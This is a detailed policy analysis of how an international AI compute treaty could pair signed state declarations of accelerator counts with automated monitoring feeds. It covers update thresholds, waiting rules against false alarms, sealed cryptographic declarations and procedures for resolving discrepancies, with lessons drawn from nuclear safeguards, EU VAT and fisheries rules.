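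Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, governments decide how to respond even to strong evidence of an explosion. Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve. The drafters probably left these decisions to governments because an accusation of nuclear testing is serious and states with their own intelligence services would not accept a verdict from a technical office.

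Unlike the other three regimes, the test ban has no periodic signed declaration, such as a yearly certification that a state carried out no tests. It can work without one partly because its sensors don't depend on the suspected state's cooperation. Vibrations from an explosion cross borders, so stations in other countries can detect a test at an undeclared site. An accelerator in a hidden hall produces no signal that a station abroad could pick up, although satellites may detect the heat of a large site. The test ban is therefore weak support for dropping declarations of compute.

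The treaty still calls for government reports on events that sensors could misread. Under Part III of the Protocol, states are to report voluntarily any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, in advance if possible, with its location, time and purpose. Mining companies sometimes set off blasts of that size, and a seismometer can't record their purpose.

### Value-added tax in the European Union

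The EU's reform of value-added tax (VAT) comes closest to replacing a declaration with an automated feed. When a business in one member state sells goods to a business in another, the seller normally charges no VAT and the buyer accounts for the tax at home. Tax authorities need to know about these sales because a fraudulent buyer can resell the goods, charge VAT to its customers and disappear with the money. At present the seller files a periodic list, usually monthly, of its total sales to each foreign customer. A seller that fails to file it, or files it incorrectly without a good reason, can lose the tax exemption on the sales.

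Council Directive 2025/516, which the member states adopted on March 11, 2025, abolishes these lists from July 1, 2030. The seller will have to issue a machine-readable electronic invoice within ten days of the sale and send its data to the tax authority at the same time. In principle the buyer reports the purchase too. This data will replace the periodic declaration, so sellers will no longer file a separate statement of the month's sales.

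The EU's 2025 VAT reform keeps the periodic VAT return. Articles 250 to 252 of the 2006 VAT Directive require each business to file a return with the information needed to calculate the tax it owes and the tax it can deduct. National law determines how the business signs or confirms it. The return covers domestic as well as cross-border sales, and some entries depend on judgement. For example, a company that buys a car has to decide how much of its use is for business.

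Spain already has a similar system. Since July 2017, its larger companies have had to send their invoice details to the tax agency electronically, generally within four days. In exchange, the agency stopped requiring some other forms, including an annual VAT summary, but the companies still file a monthly return. Spain is better evidence than the EU directive, because the directive won't end the lists until July 2030 and member states could still delay the change.

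The documents that disappeared in Spain, and will disappear across the EU, repeat facts already in the invoices. Each invoice comes from a business rather than a sensor, and the business is legally responsible for it and can be punished if it is false. The reform moves that responsibility from the monthly list to each sale.

This suggests that transfers would probably be the easiest part of a compute declaration for a treaty to automate. When a company sells 3,000 accelerators to a data center in State A, the seller already issues an invoice and usually files customs documents. If those documents went straight to the inspectorate, State A's ministry might not have to compile a separate list of transfers. The inspectorate would still miss chips that change hands without an invoice.

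### Why a state is unlike a taxpayer

A tax authority has powers over a business that no inspectorate has over a state. It can search the premises, estimate the tax if the business files nothing, and seize the money. The business owes the tax by law and can't withdraw from the VAT system over a political dispute. State A would be bound only by a treaty it had agreed to, and could stop sending data much as Russia did under New START.

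A sale also has two parties, and the buyer usually wants a correct invoice because it needs one to deduct the VAT. The authority can therefore match the buyer's report with the seller's. The IAEA likewise compares the sender's and receiver's reports on shipments of nuclear material, and twice a year it sends states the results and asks about mismatches. For compute, matching works for imports but not for stock, because no other party has a record of how many of last year's accelerators are still running in State A, or of chips that a state's own factories made for its own army.

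Abolishing a VAT form also saves far more work than abolishing State A's signatures would, because millions of businesses file VAT forms. State A would sign only two declarations a year and perhaps ten short notices a month. Most of the work of declaring is collecting the figures, and a feed can reduce that while an official still signs the result.

### How far the cases support a pattern

In all four regimes, machines took over measuring things or copying facts between records. People still made the statements about things no instrument had measured, such as a new plant, the contents of a sealed container, the cause of an explosion or the business use of a car. None of the regimes treats a machine's unreviewed reading as a state's own declaration.

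The four regimes were chosen because each resembles a compute treaty in some way, so they are not a representative sample. A wider search would find plenty of automated reporting without signatures. For example, electricity companies bill households from smart meters, and road operators charge drivers using number-plate cameras. In both cases someone with power over the payer collects small sums, and the payer can dispute the bill. These examples show that a signature is not always necessary, but they are even less like an agreement between rival governments than VAT is.

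That a signature has survived is also weak evidence that it is useful, because legislators seldom revisit old forms. The EPA wrote its certification rule in January 1993, at the same time as its rules for the monitors, and has amended it only twice, most recently in 2005. It therefore never had to decide whether to keep a signature that predated the instruments. The stronger evidence for keeping a signature is what the signer certifies. A monitor on one chimney does not measure emissions from a second, unmonitored chimney, but the representative who certifies that the plant's data are complete has a legal reason to ask whether there is one.

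## How to design a feed that prompts signed updates

A reporting clause could rely on signatures alone, on a feed alone, or on one of three combinations of the two. A state that signs a declaration commits to a count on a given date, vouches that its list is complete and puts its plans on record. Its signature also makes a false statement a breach and obliges officials to check the numbers. The table shows how much of this each of the five designs keeps.

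| Design | Gained | Lost | What survives of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declarations only | No foreign instruments in data centers | Current figures; any outside prompt between dates | Everything |
| Feed only | Daily counts at known sites | A government that answers for errors, plans and hidden sites | A dated count |
| Periodic declaration pre-filled from the feed | Less work, fewer clerical errors | A separate count to compare with the feed | Everything on paper, but weaker checking |
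| Readings stand unless the state corrects them by a deadline | Daily counts that bind the state | Evidence that any official looked | A dated count and a possible breach, for connected sites only |
| Feed triggers an attested update | A signed count soon after each large change | Signatures on small changes | Everything, if regular full declarations continue |

### Signatures alone, or a feed alone

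Signed declarations alone are probably the easiest design to negotiate, because no state has to allow a rival's instruments in its data centers. Five-day notices would keep the record fairly current, but if State A's ministry overlooked a delivery of 3,000 accelerators, nothing would prompt it to correct the record before the next half-yearly count.

With a feed alone, the inspectorate would know every morning how many enrolled accelerators had responded, but it would have to work out itself which sites to connect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements and expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations that states make on joining. They cite a catalogue of large data centers that the research group Epoch AI located using permits, company documents and satellite images. Those sites hold 15%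 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies would find more, and Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Still, if State A's sites were equally hard to find, an inspectorate using the same methods would start with 75,000 of the state's 500,000 accelerators.

Someone also has to interpret a feed's readings, for example to determine why 3,000 chips have stopped responding. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines a more ambitious idea, international agreements that computer code would enforce automatically. It concludes that such enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party would still have to arbitrate.

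### Three ways to combine them

Some tax authorities fill in people's returns and ask them to check and approve the result. An inspectorate could do the same with State A's declaration. On July 1 the official would receive ten rows from the feed, correct them, add the chips in storage and the construction plans, and sign. If the official signed within five days instead of a month, the worst shortfall in the record would fall from 210,000 accelerators to 185,000, which is still large.

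The drawback of pre-filling is that the signed figure becomes a copy of the feed's, so comparing the two can't reveal errors. If a software fault left 2,000 chips at the fourth site out of the feed, a hand count would expose the error, but a pre-filled row would copy it into the declaration, and a busy official would probably approve a form that looks complete. The treaty could require site operators to submit their own counts before they see the feed's. The form could also leave the line about other sites blank, so that the official has to name one or write "nothing to declare".

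Alternatively, each reading could count as State A's own statement unless State A corrected it within, say, ten days. States already accept silence as consent to some rules. For example, technical amendments to SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, take effect on a set date unless enough states object. But silence about a fact is harder to interpret. State A would have to check 3,650 readings a year to keep wrong numbers from becoming its official statements, and if it didn't check, its silence would mean only that nobody had looked. The readings also wouldn't cover an eleventh site, so State A could leave them all uncorrected without claiming anything about whether such a site existed.

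In the last design, the feed triggers signed updates, so State A is still responsible for what each update contains but no longer chooses when to send it. For changes too small to trigger an update, the treaty could apply the silence rule and accept the feed's readings unless State A corrects them, since no single one matters much.

### Choosing the threshold

Each of State A's ten sites adds about 100 accelerators a day. If State A must sign an update whenever a site's count differs from the last signed count by 2,500, each site needs an update every 25 days, and the ten sites together need about 144 a year. Just before the updates fall due, up to 2,500 accelerators at each site, or 25,000 in all, are missing from the signed counts.

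| Threshold per site | Days to reach it | Updates a year | Most accelerators unattested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 360 | 10,000 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 144 | 25,000 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 60 | 60,000 |

In every row, the last two columns multiply to 3.6 million, which is State A's yearly growth of 360,000 times its ten sites, so halving the unattested number doubles the paperwork.

A national trigger is a better compromise. If State A owes one update covering all ten sites whenever its total has changed by 10,000, it sends 36 a year and never has more than 10,000 accelerators unattested. Each update takes more work, because ten sites have to confirm their numbers. Transfers within the country also leave the national total unchanged, even if 20,000 chips move from the first site to the second. The clause should therefore require an update when the total changes by 10,000 or any one site changes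 by 2,500. With steady growth, each site would add only 1,000 between national updates, so the site threshold would trigger an update only when something unusual happened.

The wording of the trigger matters as much as the number:

- **What the feed's count is compared with.** It should be the last signed number. If the rule compared each reading with the previous day's, State A could move 2,000 chips every day and never owe an update.
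- **Arrivals and departures.** The rule should count them separately. Otherwise 3,000 chips could arrive at a site in the month that 2,900 others left for a hidden hall, and the net change would be 100.
- **"At least" or "more than".** If chips arrive in monthly batches of 3,000, a threshold of "at least 6,000" produces an update after every second delivery, or 60 a year. "More than 6,000" produces one after every third, or 40 a year.
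- **Chips in crates.** A signed number that includes them will exceed the feed's count by up to 3,000 after each delivery and set off the trigger for no good reason. Updates should list installed and stored chips separately, and the trigger should use only the installed ones.

A government that knows the threshold can stay under it. With a site threshold of 2,500 chips and no national threshold, State A could remove 2,400 chips from each of its ten sites without having to sign an update. Those 24,000 chips would need 482 days to finish the forbidden training run of 10^27 operations. With a site threshold of 6,000, State A could remove 5,900 chips from each site, and those 59,000 chips would need 196 days. In either case, State A would have to sign at least one false half-yearly declaration before the run ended, which is a good reason to keep those declarations.

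Prompt notices of deliveries would keep the record more current than any of these triggers, but would require about 120 notices a year. Parties could adopt both notices and a trigger, and the trigger would then be needed mainly when State A had failed to send a notice.

### Why a trigger needs a waiting rule

Suppose a site's reading has a 1% chance each day of being wrong by more than the threshold, perhaps because a network fault has stopped thousands of chips from responding. Ten sites produce 3,650 daily readings a year, so about 36 would be false alarms. With 144 genuine triggers, one alarm in five would be false. With the 6,000 threshold, which produces 60 genuine triggers, almost two in five would be false. Officials facing that many false alarms would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

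Rival governments could overreact to faults in a feed. A working draft on monitoring AI data centers, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifying side treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It also warns against dismissing violations as bugs, because a state that can plausibly blame malfunctions has less reason to fear detection.

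The simplest remedy is to require three bad days in a row at the same site before the trigger fires. If errors are independent, the chance that any particular three days are all wrong is one in a million. With 3,650 readings a year, a false trigger would happen about once in 270 years. The delay matters little, because a site adds only 300 accelerators in three days.

Real faults are often not independent, because a broken sensor stays broken until someone repairs it. Five week-long faults produce 35 bad readings, also about 1% of the year's total, and all five would outlast the three-day wait. A faulty software update could hit all ten sites at once and produce ten alarms on the same day. A waiting rule therefore removes brief errors but not lasting ones. The average error rate doesn't show which kind a system has, so the parties would need a trial period to find out.

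An eight-day wait would outlast week-long faults but would also delay every genuine update. Adding a power meter as a second instrument is probably better. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 chips at the first site stop responding. If someone has removed them, the site's power draw should fall by about 7 megawatts from its usual 70. If the draw hasn't changed, a network fault is more likely. A power meter is much better at showing how a site has changed since the previous week than at counting its chips. A steady reading isn't conclusive, though, because a determined cheat could run heaters to replace the lost draw.

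The three-day rule also lets a state disconnect chips for two days, reconnect them for one, and repeat this indefinitely, keeping them out of the feed two-thirds of the time. Adding a second condition, such as five bad days in any 30, would close most of this loophole. If errors were independent, this condition would cause a false alarm less than once in 20 years.

### The case for making feeds primary

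Some researchers would instead make monitoring the main source of information. Leklem and Maheshwari make this case in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, using the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. During a research sprint in April 2026, they analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with more parties, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4%. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

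From this they conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports, cloud-use patterns and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would also visit sites to follow up anomalies, respond to requests from states and routinely check the largest facilities.

Leklem and Maheshwari's best argument is for automatic triggers, which would keep verification from depending on a government's willingness to accuse another. Many treaties let one state demand an inspection of another, but the two observe that states don't use this right when the suspect has a great power as its patron. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports their point. Several governments publicly accused Syria of chemical attacks while Russia was protecting it, yet none used the Convention's right to demand a challenge inspection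 there. A trigger would have spared them that choice, because the request would have gone out automatically when a measurement crossed a threshold that every party, including Syria, had accepted in advance.

This argument works well for an attested update because the consequence is mild. State A would only have to sign a new number, which it could do without admitting a fault, and its neighbours would not have accused it of anything. An automatic inspection would be harder to accept. If a satellite image suggested an undeclared eleventh site, some government or the inspectorate would still have to raise the matter openly.

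The statistics give weaker support for putting monitoring first. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed the same 99 mechanisms and counted 61 as bilateral, which leaves 38 multilateral, so the 47.4% is 18 mechanisms. Only about 21 of the 99 have institutional inspectors, so reclassifying one would move any percentage for that group by almost five points. The two teams also differ on whether the 99 mechanisms come from 33 agreements or 31.

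The sample is also selective. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full database covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The 99 mechanisms therefore show what states agreed to in the minority of treaties where they accepted verification, not how well any of it worked. Leklem and Maheshwari's own example of remote monitoring, the IAEA's always-on cameras and seals, operates at facilities that states have declared, so it supports using monitoring together with declarations but not putting monitoring ahead of them.

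A third team, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), used the database in *Trust but Quantify* to score the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The three US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties scored highest: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.74). The team attributes this to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. Treaties with many parties had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth, at 48.82, and its restrictions fell almost entirely on Iran. The scores also depend on weights that the team chose.

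Miars and colleagues doubt that states would accept deep access to AI systems or training data, but they think reporting duties and triggers could carry over from arms control. Both enthusiasts for monitoring and sceptics could therefore support a feed that only prompts signed updates.

### Secrecy and sovereignty

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the dispute as a warning for AI, but notes that the two sides also disagreed about other things. A daily reading is much less intrusive than a visit from inspectors, but governments that fought over a difference of four visits a year would scrutinize a clause that called for 3,650 readings.

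States would have practical reasons to resist a feed, as well as pride. It could show rivals when a state had started a large project, which data halls its army used and how quickly it put new chips into service. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) describe the same problem in arms control, using the political scientist Jane Vaynman's term "transparency-security tradeoff". Data that reassures other parties can also help them plan an attack, which Perry and Zhukov say has so far blocked any treaty that limits warheads directly.

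A trigger needs less data than most feeds would collect. The inspectorate needs only one count per site per day, not temperatures, utilisation or customers' names. Instruments could even compare the count with the threshold on site and report only whether the threshold had been reached, but the inspectorate would then have no history to examine if it suspected a fault.

### How one draft treaty combines the two

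*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed model for combining declarations with continuous checks. It includes the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the proposal, is a US non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans.

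Article V first requires each state to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. The state must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the treaty's technical body must approve the transfer in advance. Broken or surplus chips count as working until that body certifies their destruction, which removes much of the doubt about chips that have stopped sending data.

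Article VII adds continuous on-site verification at the declared facilities. The technical body may use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and operators' statements of what they ran. If these methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues start with people on site because they expect chip owners to find ways around today's remote monitoring.

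On its own, State A's 90-day register could fall 90,000 accelerators behind, but the transfer notices would disclose each delivery two weeks before it arrived. At ten deliveries a month, State A would need about 120 approvals a year. Article V doesn't specify which official submits the register.

The draft has no trigger, meaning that no article requires a state to update the register early when a power reading or camera image changes. If the monitoring data and the register don't match, a state can raise a concern under Article XI, and the other side must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Leklem and Maheshwari want triggers to remove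 this weakness. One more sentence in Article V could add a trigger by requiring an updated register within five days of any change above a set size, as well as every 90 days.

Most of the draft goes well beyond what a reporting treaty needs, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. Their staged plan is a more modest model. In its second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures that include the location and capacity of their data centers.

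The draft is also useful on sensitive sites. Military and intelligence facilities could have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, and a feed may be the less intrusive choice there. But under Article X the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, and Article XII permits military action against AI hardware as a last resort, so a state that feared such action would see the register as a list of targets.

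### Sealed declarations

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a declaration for a state with exactly that fear, North Korea. The state commits itself to a complete list of sites at the start but reveals the entries one at a time. For State A it would work like this:

1. The ministry writes an entry for each site, with its location, its number of accelerators and a long random number.
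2. A computer converts each entry into a hash, a short string of fixed length. Any change to the entry produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the entry.
3. The computer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single top hash remains.
4. State A gives the inspectorate only the top hash.
5. To reveal the fourth site later, State A hands over that entry and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the top one. If the result matches, the entry was in the original declaration and nobody has altered it. The other entries stay hidden.

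Without the random number, anyone who knew a site's location could find its count by hashing every possible value from 0 to 100,000 and seeing which result matched. Each entry also includes a second random number, supplied by the inspectors. The second number and the top hash together date the entry, because State A must have written it after receiving that number and before the top hash was delivered.

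The escrow also lets inspectors test whether a declaration is complete. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 squares, each about a mile across, and give every square an entry, even if it is empty. If inspectors suspect a particular building, they send its coordinates, and the state must open that square's entry. The proof for one square takes 18 neighbouring hashes, less than a kilobyte of data. An empty entry, which has no equivalent in a feed, is a specific claim that the state made before it knew anyone would ask, and an inspection can test it.

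A top hash discloses nothing, so State A could file one every day. Inspectors could then count the chips at the fourth site on a surprise visit and ask State A to open that morning's entry, as with a mailbox declaration whose contents stay secret until someone checks them. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests a way to choose the sites fairly. In its example, a state uses a cryptographically protected declaration to help demonstrate that its missile silos are empty, and a public source of random numbers determines which silos it shows. An official wouldn't have to sign 365 hashes a year if, under the treaty, each half-yearly signature certified all the hashes since the last one.

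Perry and Zhukov propose even more frequent filing for nuclear warheads. A state's own inventory database would issue a sealed update whenever a warhead moves or changes status, several times a day if necessary. Each update incorporates the one before it, so the state can't rewrite its history. Each also comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden data satisfies a rule without revealing the data. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The same technique could in principle run a trigger at a secret site. State A would prove each day that the sealed count was within 2,500 of the last signed number, without revealing either figure.

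A sealed declaration proves that State A hasn't changed its account, but not that the account was true. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system depends on accurate databases, and argue that nuclear powers keep theirs accurate because a false one could make them lose track of a weapon. That argument is weaker for accelerators, because although a company keeps good records of expensive equipment, an army that left 50,000 chips off its books would run no comparable danger. The inspectorate also needs a further proof to check the total of the sealed counts against a cap. And when it asks State A to open a particular square, it reveals what it suspects.

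Related techniques could seal a record of what the chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and time-stamp all traffic between a data center and the outside world, so that the operator must later show that its declared work matches the record. The proposal does not cover undeclared data centers.

### What the clause must fix

A drafter who chooses the trigger design has to settle at least five things. The values below are for State A. If its growth stayed steady, they would leave at most about 18,000 of its accelerators without a signature at any time.

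1. **Threshold.** State A owes an update when installed accelerators change by 2,500 at one site or 10,000 in total since the last signed number. A real clause should state these figures in processing performance, for example as H100-equivalents, and let a technical body revise them.
2. **Waiting period.** The duty begins after three consecutive days above the threshold, or five days in any 30. State A must see the same readings as the inspectorate, or it won't know that the period has begun. Separate rules have to cover days when the feed sends nothing.
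3. **Deadline.** The signed update is due five days after the waiting period ends. It gives the count on the day the site or the national total crossed the threshold, the new total and the reason for the change.
4. **Signatory.** The treaty names an office, such as the technology minister, and a deputy who can sign in the minister's absence. Thirty-six updates a year are too many for a head of government, but a site manager's signature wouldn't commit the state.
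5. **Regular full declaration.** Every six months State A signs a complete list, whether or not any trigger has fired. The list covers chips in storage and construction plans, gives the trigger a new baseline, and includes the sentence that State A has no other accelerators it must declare. Without this duty, a state that built only at unconnected sites would never have to sign anything again.

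## What to do when the feed and the declaration disagree

Even with a good trigger, the feed and State A's last signed number will differ on most days, because they cover slightly different things at different times. The inspectorate needs a routine for finding out why, one that treats honest errors as ordinary without giving a dishonest state an easy excuse.

### Discrepancies and anomalies in nuclear safeguards

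Nuclear inspectors separate differences that need an explanation from conditions that might point to cheating. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within a plant's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of them and what inspectors, cameras and seals have recorded. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or another problem that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Examples of anomalies include denying inspectors access they are entitled to, tampering with the agency's equipment, and a question that follow-up work has failed to settle.

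If State A declares 50,000 accelerators at its first site and the feed shows 46,200, the inspectorate has a discrepancy. If State A then refuses to let inspectors into the workshop where it says the missing 3,800 are under repair, the refusal is an anomaly, even if every chip is there. A discrepancy can also be a possible anomaly if it is large enough. In nuclear safeguards, if nobody can explain such a discrepancy, the IAEA may conclude that declared material is missing.

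Most disagreements between the feed and the declaration probably have innocent causes. Anomalies and discrepancies at nuclear plants "normally result from innocent causes", according to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a report by Pacific Northwest Laboratory for the IAEA's safeguards programme, though its abstract gives no rate. Accelerators break, move and get replaced more often than fuel rods do, so the share of discrepancies with innocent causes is probably at least as high for compute.

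The IAEA usually sends a state a formal statement within 60 days of each inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. That schedule would be too slow for compute, because State A's first site adds 6,000 accelerators in 60 days, which would make the original difference hard to reconstruct.

### Causes and their signs

| Cause | Feed compared with declaration | Sign |
|---|---|---|
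| Different closing dates | Higher or lower | The gap equals the deliveries between the two dates |
| Different definitions | Higher or lower | The gap stays the same for months and matches one category, such as spares |
| Clerical error | Higher or lower | One row is wrong, and the site's invoices agree with the feed |
| Sensor fault | Higher or lower | One instrument changes abruptly while others at the site stay steady |
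| Equipment switched off or moved | Lower, but higher at a site that receives it | Power and chip responses fall together, on the date in the work orders |
| Interference | Higher, lower or equal | Broken seals, missing video, or outages that cluster around deliveries and visits |
| Concealment | Higher, lower or equal | Explanations keep changing, or one serial number appears in two places |

Checking for the first three causes takes only arithmetic and paperwork. Each of State A's sites adds about 100 accelerators a day, so a gap of 1,500 at one site suggests that the two counts are 15 days apart. A gap divisible by nine may mean that someone swapped two neighbouring digits, because that mistake always produces a multiple of nine. For example, an official who types 53,600 instead of 56,300 creates a gap of 2,700. About one gap in nine is divisible by nine by chance, so this is only a hint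 about where to look.

Interference and concealment are harder to recognise because a competent cheat would imitate an innocent cause or leave no gap at all. The IAEA lists methods a state might use to hide a diversion, and notes that concealment may begin before any material is removed. Most of these methods have an obvious equivalent for accelerators. State A could overstate how many chips it had scrapped or understate how many had arrived. It could install dummy servers, delay inspectors at the gate, or borrow 3,000 chips from its second site for the day of an inspection at its first. Inspectors can counter borrowing by recording serial numbers and visiting both sites on the same day.

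### The EU's fisheries rules as a model

The European Union limits how much fish each member state's fleet may catch. During a fishing trip, a tracking device automatically transmits the vessel's position. The captain records the catch in a logbook and later submits a declaration of what the vessel landed. The authorities therefore have both an automated feed and a human declaration about the same trip.

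Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1224/2009* (2009), each member state must run a computer system that identifies inconsistencies, errors and missing information immediately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196* (2025) lists the comparisons that every national system must make. They include:

- whether the logbook has at least one entry for each day the vessel was away from port
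- whether the catch of each species in the logbook matches the landing declaration
- whether the landing declaration matches the sales notes
- whether the master of a larger vessel sent the logbook data before entering port

The last check works like a mailbox declaration, since the vessel's master has to commit to a figure before anyone on the quay can weigh the fish. To avoid false alarms when a vessel unloads one trip's catch in several places, the rules also require the system to add up the separate declarations, using the trip's identification number where there is one. State A would need to combine records in the same way for a delivery of 3,000 accelerators that arrived on four trucks over two days.

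Officials have to deal with any inconsistency the computers find, a duty the European Union tightened in a 2023 amendment. The member state must investigate, document what it did, and send the results to the European Commission on request. If it suspects an infringement, it must also take immediate enforcement measures. The database must flag every corrected figure and record the reason for the correction. If the Commission finds an inconsistency itself, it may require the member state to investigate and make any necessary correction, after presenting its evidence and consulting that state.

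The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 404/2011* (2011) are still the clearest text on how to correct a record, but the European Commission has repealed them. The 2025 regulation keeps most of their substance but drops some explicit wording.

| Subject | 2011 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a correction | Recorded | Recorded, with the date |
| Original entry | Kept beside the corrected one | No such sentence in the validation chapter, but a correction sent to another authority must link to the original report |
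| Repeated cases | Authorities can retrieve vessels, masters and operators with repeated inconsistencies over the past three years | Authorities keep the data for at least three years, with no explicit duty to identify repeat cases |
| Application | Until January 9, 2026, with exceptions for some small vessels | Validation chapter from January 10, 2027 |

For most vessels, neither set of detailed validation rules applies in December 2026. Member states must still follow the basic regulation, including its rule on flagging corrections. A drafter could take the list of comparisons from the 2025 text, and the wording on original entries and repeated cases from the 2011 text.

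Repeated equipment faults can also lead to an investigation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), the monitoring centre contacts the master when a vessel's position data has been missing for 12 hours. If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, the member state must have the device thoroughly checked and investigate whether anyone has tampered with it. As with a trigger, this doesn't require anyone to accuse the master first. A compute treaty could likewise require the instruments at a site to be examined after the site's fourth unexplained fault in a year.

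The fisheries model is less suitable here because in fisheries, national authorities check private vessels, whereas under a compute treaty State A would be checking itself. The inspectorate should therefore run the comparisons, and State A should receive the same results on the same day.

### The procedure in order

The steps below begin with the cheapest and the least accusatory. The figures are suggestions for State A.

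1. **Keep both records.** The inspectorate stores the feed's reading and the signed figure, with their dates, and nobody overwrites either. Which of them counts toward a cap in the meantime needs a separate rule.
2. **Check timing and definitions.** The inspectorate adjusts both counts to the same day and the same categories. It can do this within two days, before it contacts State A.
3. **Ask for clarification by a deadline.** The request gives both figures and the readings behind them, and doesn't suggest a cause. State A has ten days to answer.
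4. **Correct openly.** Whoever made the error issues a correction that shows the old figure, the new figure, the reason and the date. This applies to the inspectorate too if the feed was wrong.
5. **Inspect.** If the answer is late, incomplete or unconvincing, inspectors count the equipment and compare serial numbers.
6. **Refer the matter upward.** If the inspection fails to settle the question, or State A refuses it, the inspectorate reports to the treaty's governing body.

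The ten-day deadline is a compromise. When one EU country asks another for information about a possible fisheries infringement, the European Commission's 2025 rules allow four weeks for an answer. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues allows five days for clarifying a concern. Collecting repair records from one data center should take a few days, but a ministry may need longer if it has to question several companies. The fisheries rules also usefully require a country that can't meet the deadline to explain why in writing and say when it expects to reply.

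A signed update prompted by a trigger gives a new number but doesn't explain why the old one differed from the feed, so this procedure has to run as well. Otherwise, State A could close every discrepancy by signing whatever the feed showed, and 3,800 accelerators could disappear from its records without anyone asking where they went.

### A shortfall at State A's first site

Suppose State A declares 50,000 accelerators at its first site. The feed's power meter shows 64.7 megawatts, which at 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator implies about 46,200. The gap of 3,800 remains after the inspectorate adjusts both counts to the same date. State A replies that 2,100 accelerators are under repair and another 900 are in transit to its fourth site.

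| Step | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Declared | 50,000 |
| Under repair | −2,100 |
| In transit | −900 |
| Expected to be running | 47,000 |
| Estimated from power use | 46,200 |
| Unexplained | 800 |

The inspectorate shouldn't take State A's word that the chips are under repair or in transit, because a state that had removed 1,000 chips could list them as broken. State A should supply serial numbers for all 3,000. If 100 of the 2,100 chips supposedly under repair were missing, a random sample of 30 would have about a 77% chance of including at least one of them. The 900 chips in transit should arrive at the fourth site within days. The inspectorate could skip queries about very small mismatches, as the IAEA does when an unmatched nuclear shipment is below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, or 16 grams of plutonium.

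Whether the remaining 800 accelerators matter depends on the accuracy of the power estimate. If its standard error (how far such estimates typically miss) is 500 accelerators, the gap is 1.6 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest site would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. Monthly comparisons at ten honest sites would produce about 13 such gaps a year. If the inspectorate investigated only gaps above three standard errors, or 1,500 accelerators, it would have about one false alarm every three years.

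To achieve a standard error of 500, engineers would have to know the power use per accelerator to within about 1%, or 14 watts. Baker and colleagues describe why this is difficult. A chip's power use varies with the type of calculation, the traffic to its memory, its clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput rose and fell by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A meter for the whole building also measures power used by cooling and other equipment, which engineers must estimate and subtract. Meters on the power unit that serves each server would reduce that error but would require many more instruments.

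Baker and colleagues also warn about a related problem that arises when a verifier estimates a site's computing from its power use. If the verifier assumes that chips run more efficiently than they do in practice, its estimate will be too high, and an honest operator won't be able to account for the difference. They suggest assuming an efficiency that operators can achieve, and offering technical help to reach it. For State A, the inspectorate could calibrate the power allowance at each site instead of using 1.4 kilowatts everywhere. An allowance of 1.376 kilowatts would account for the 800 missing accelerators.

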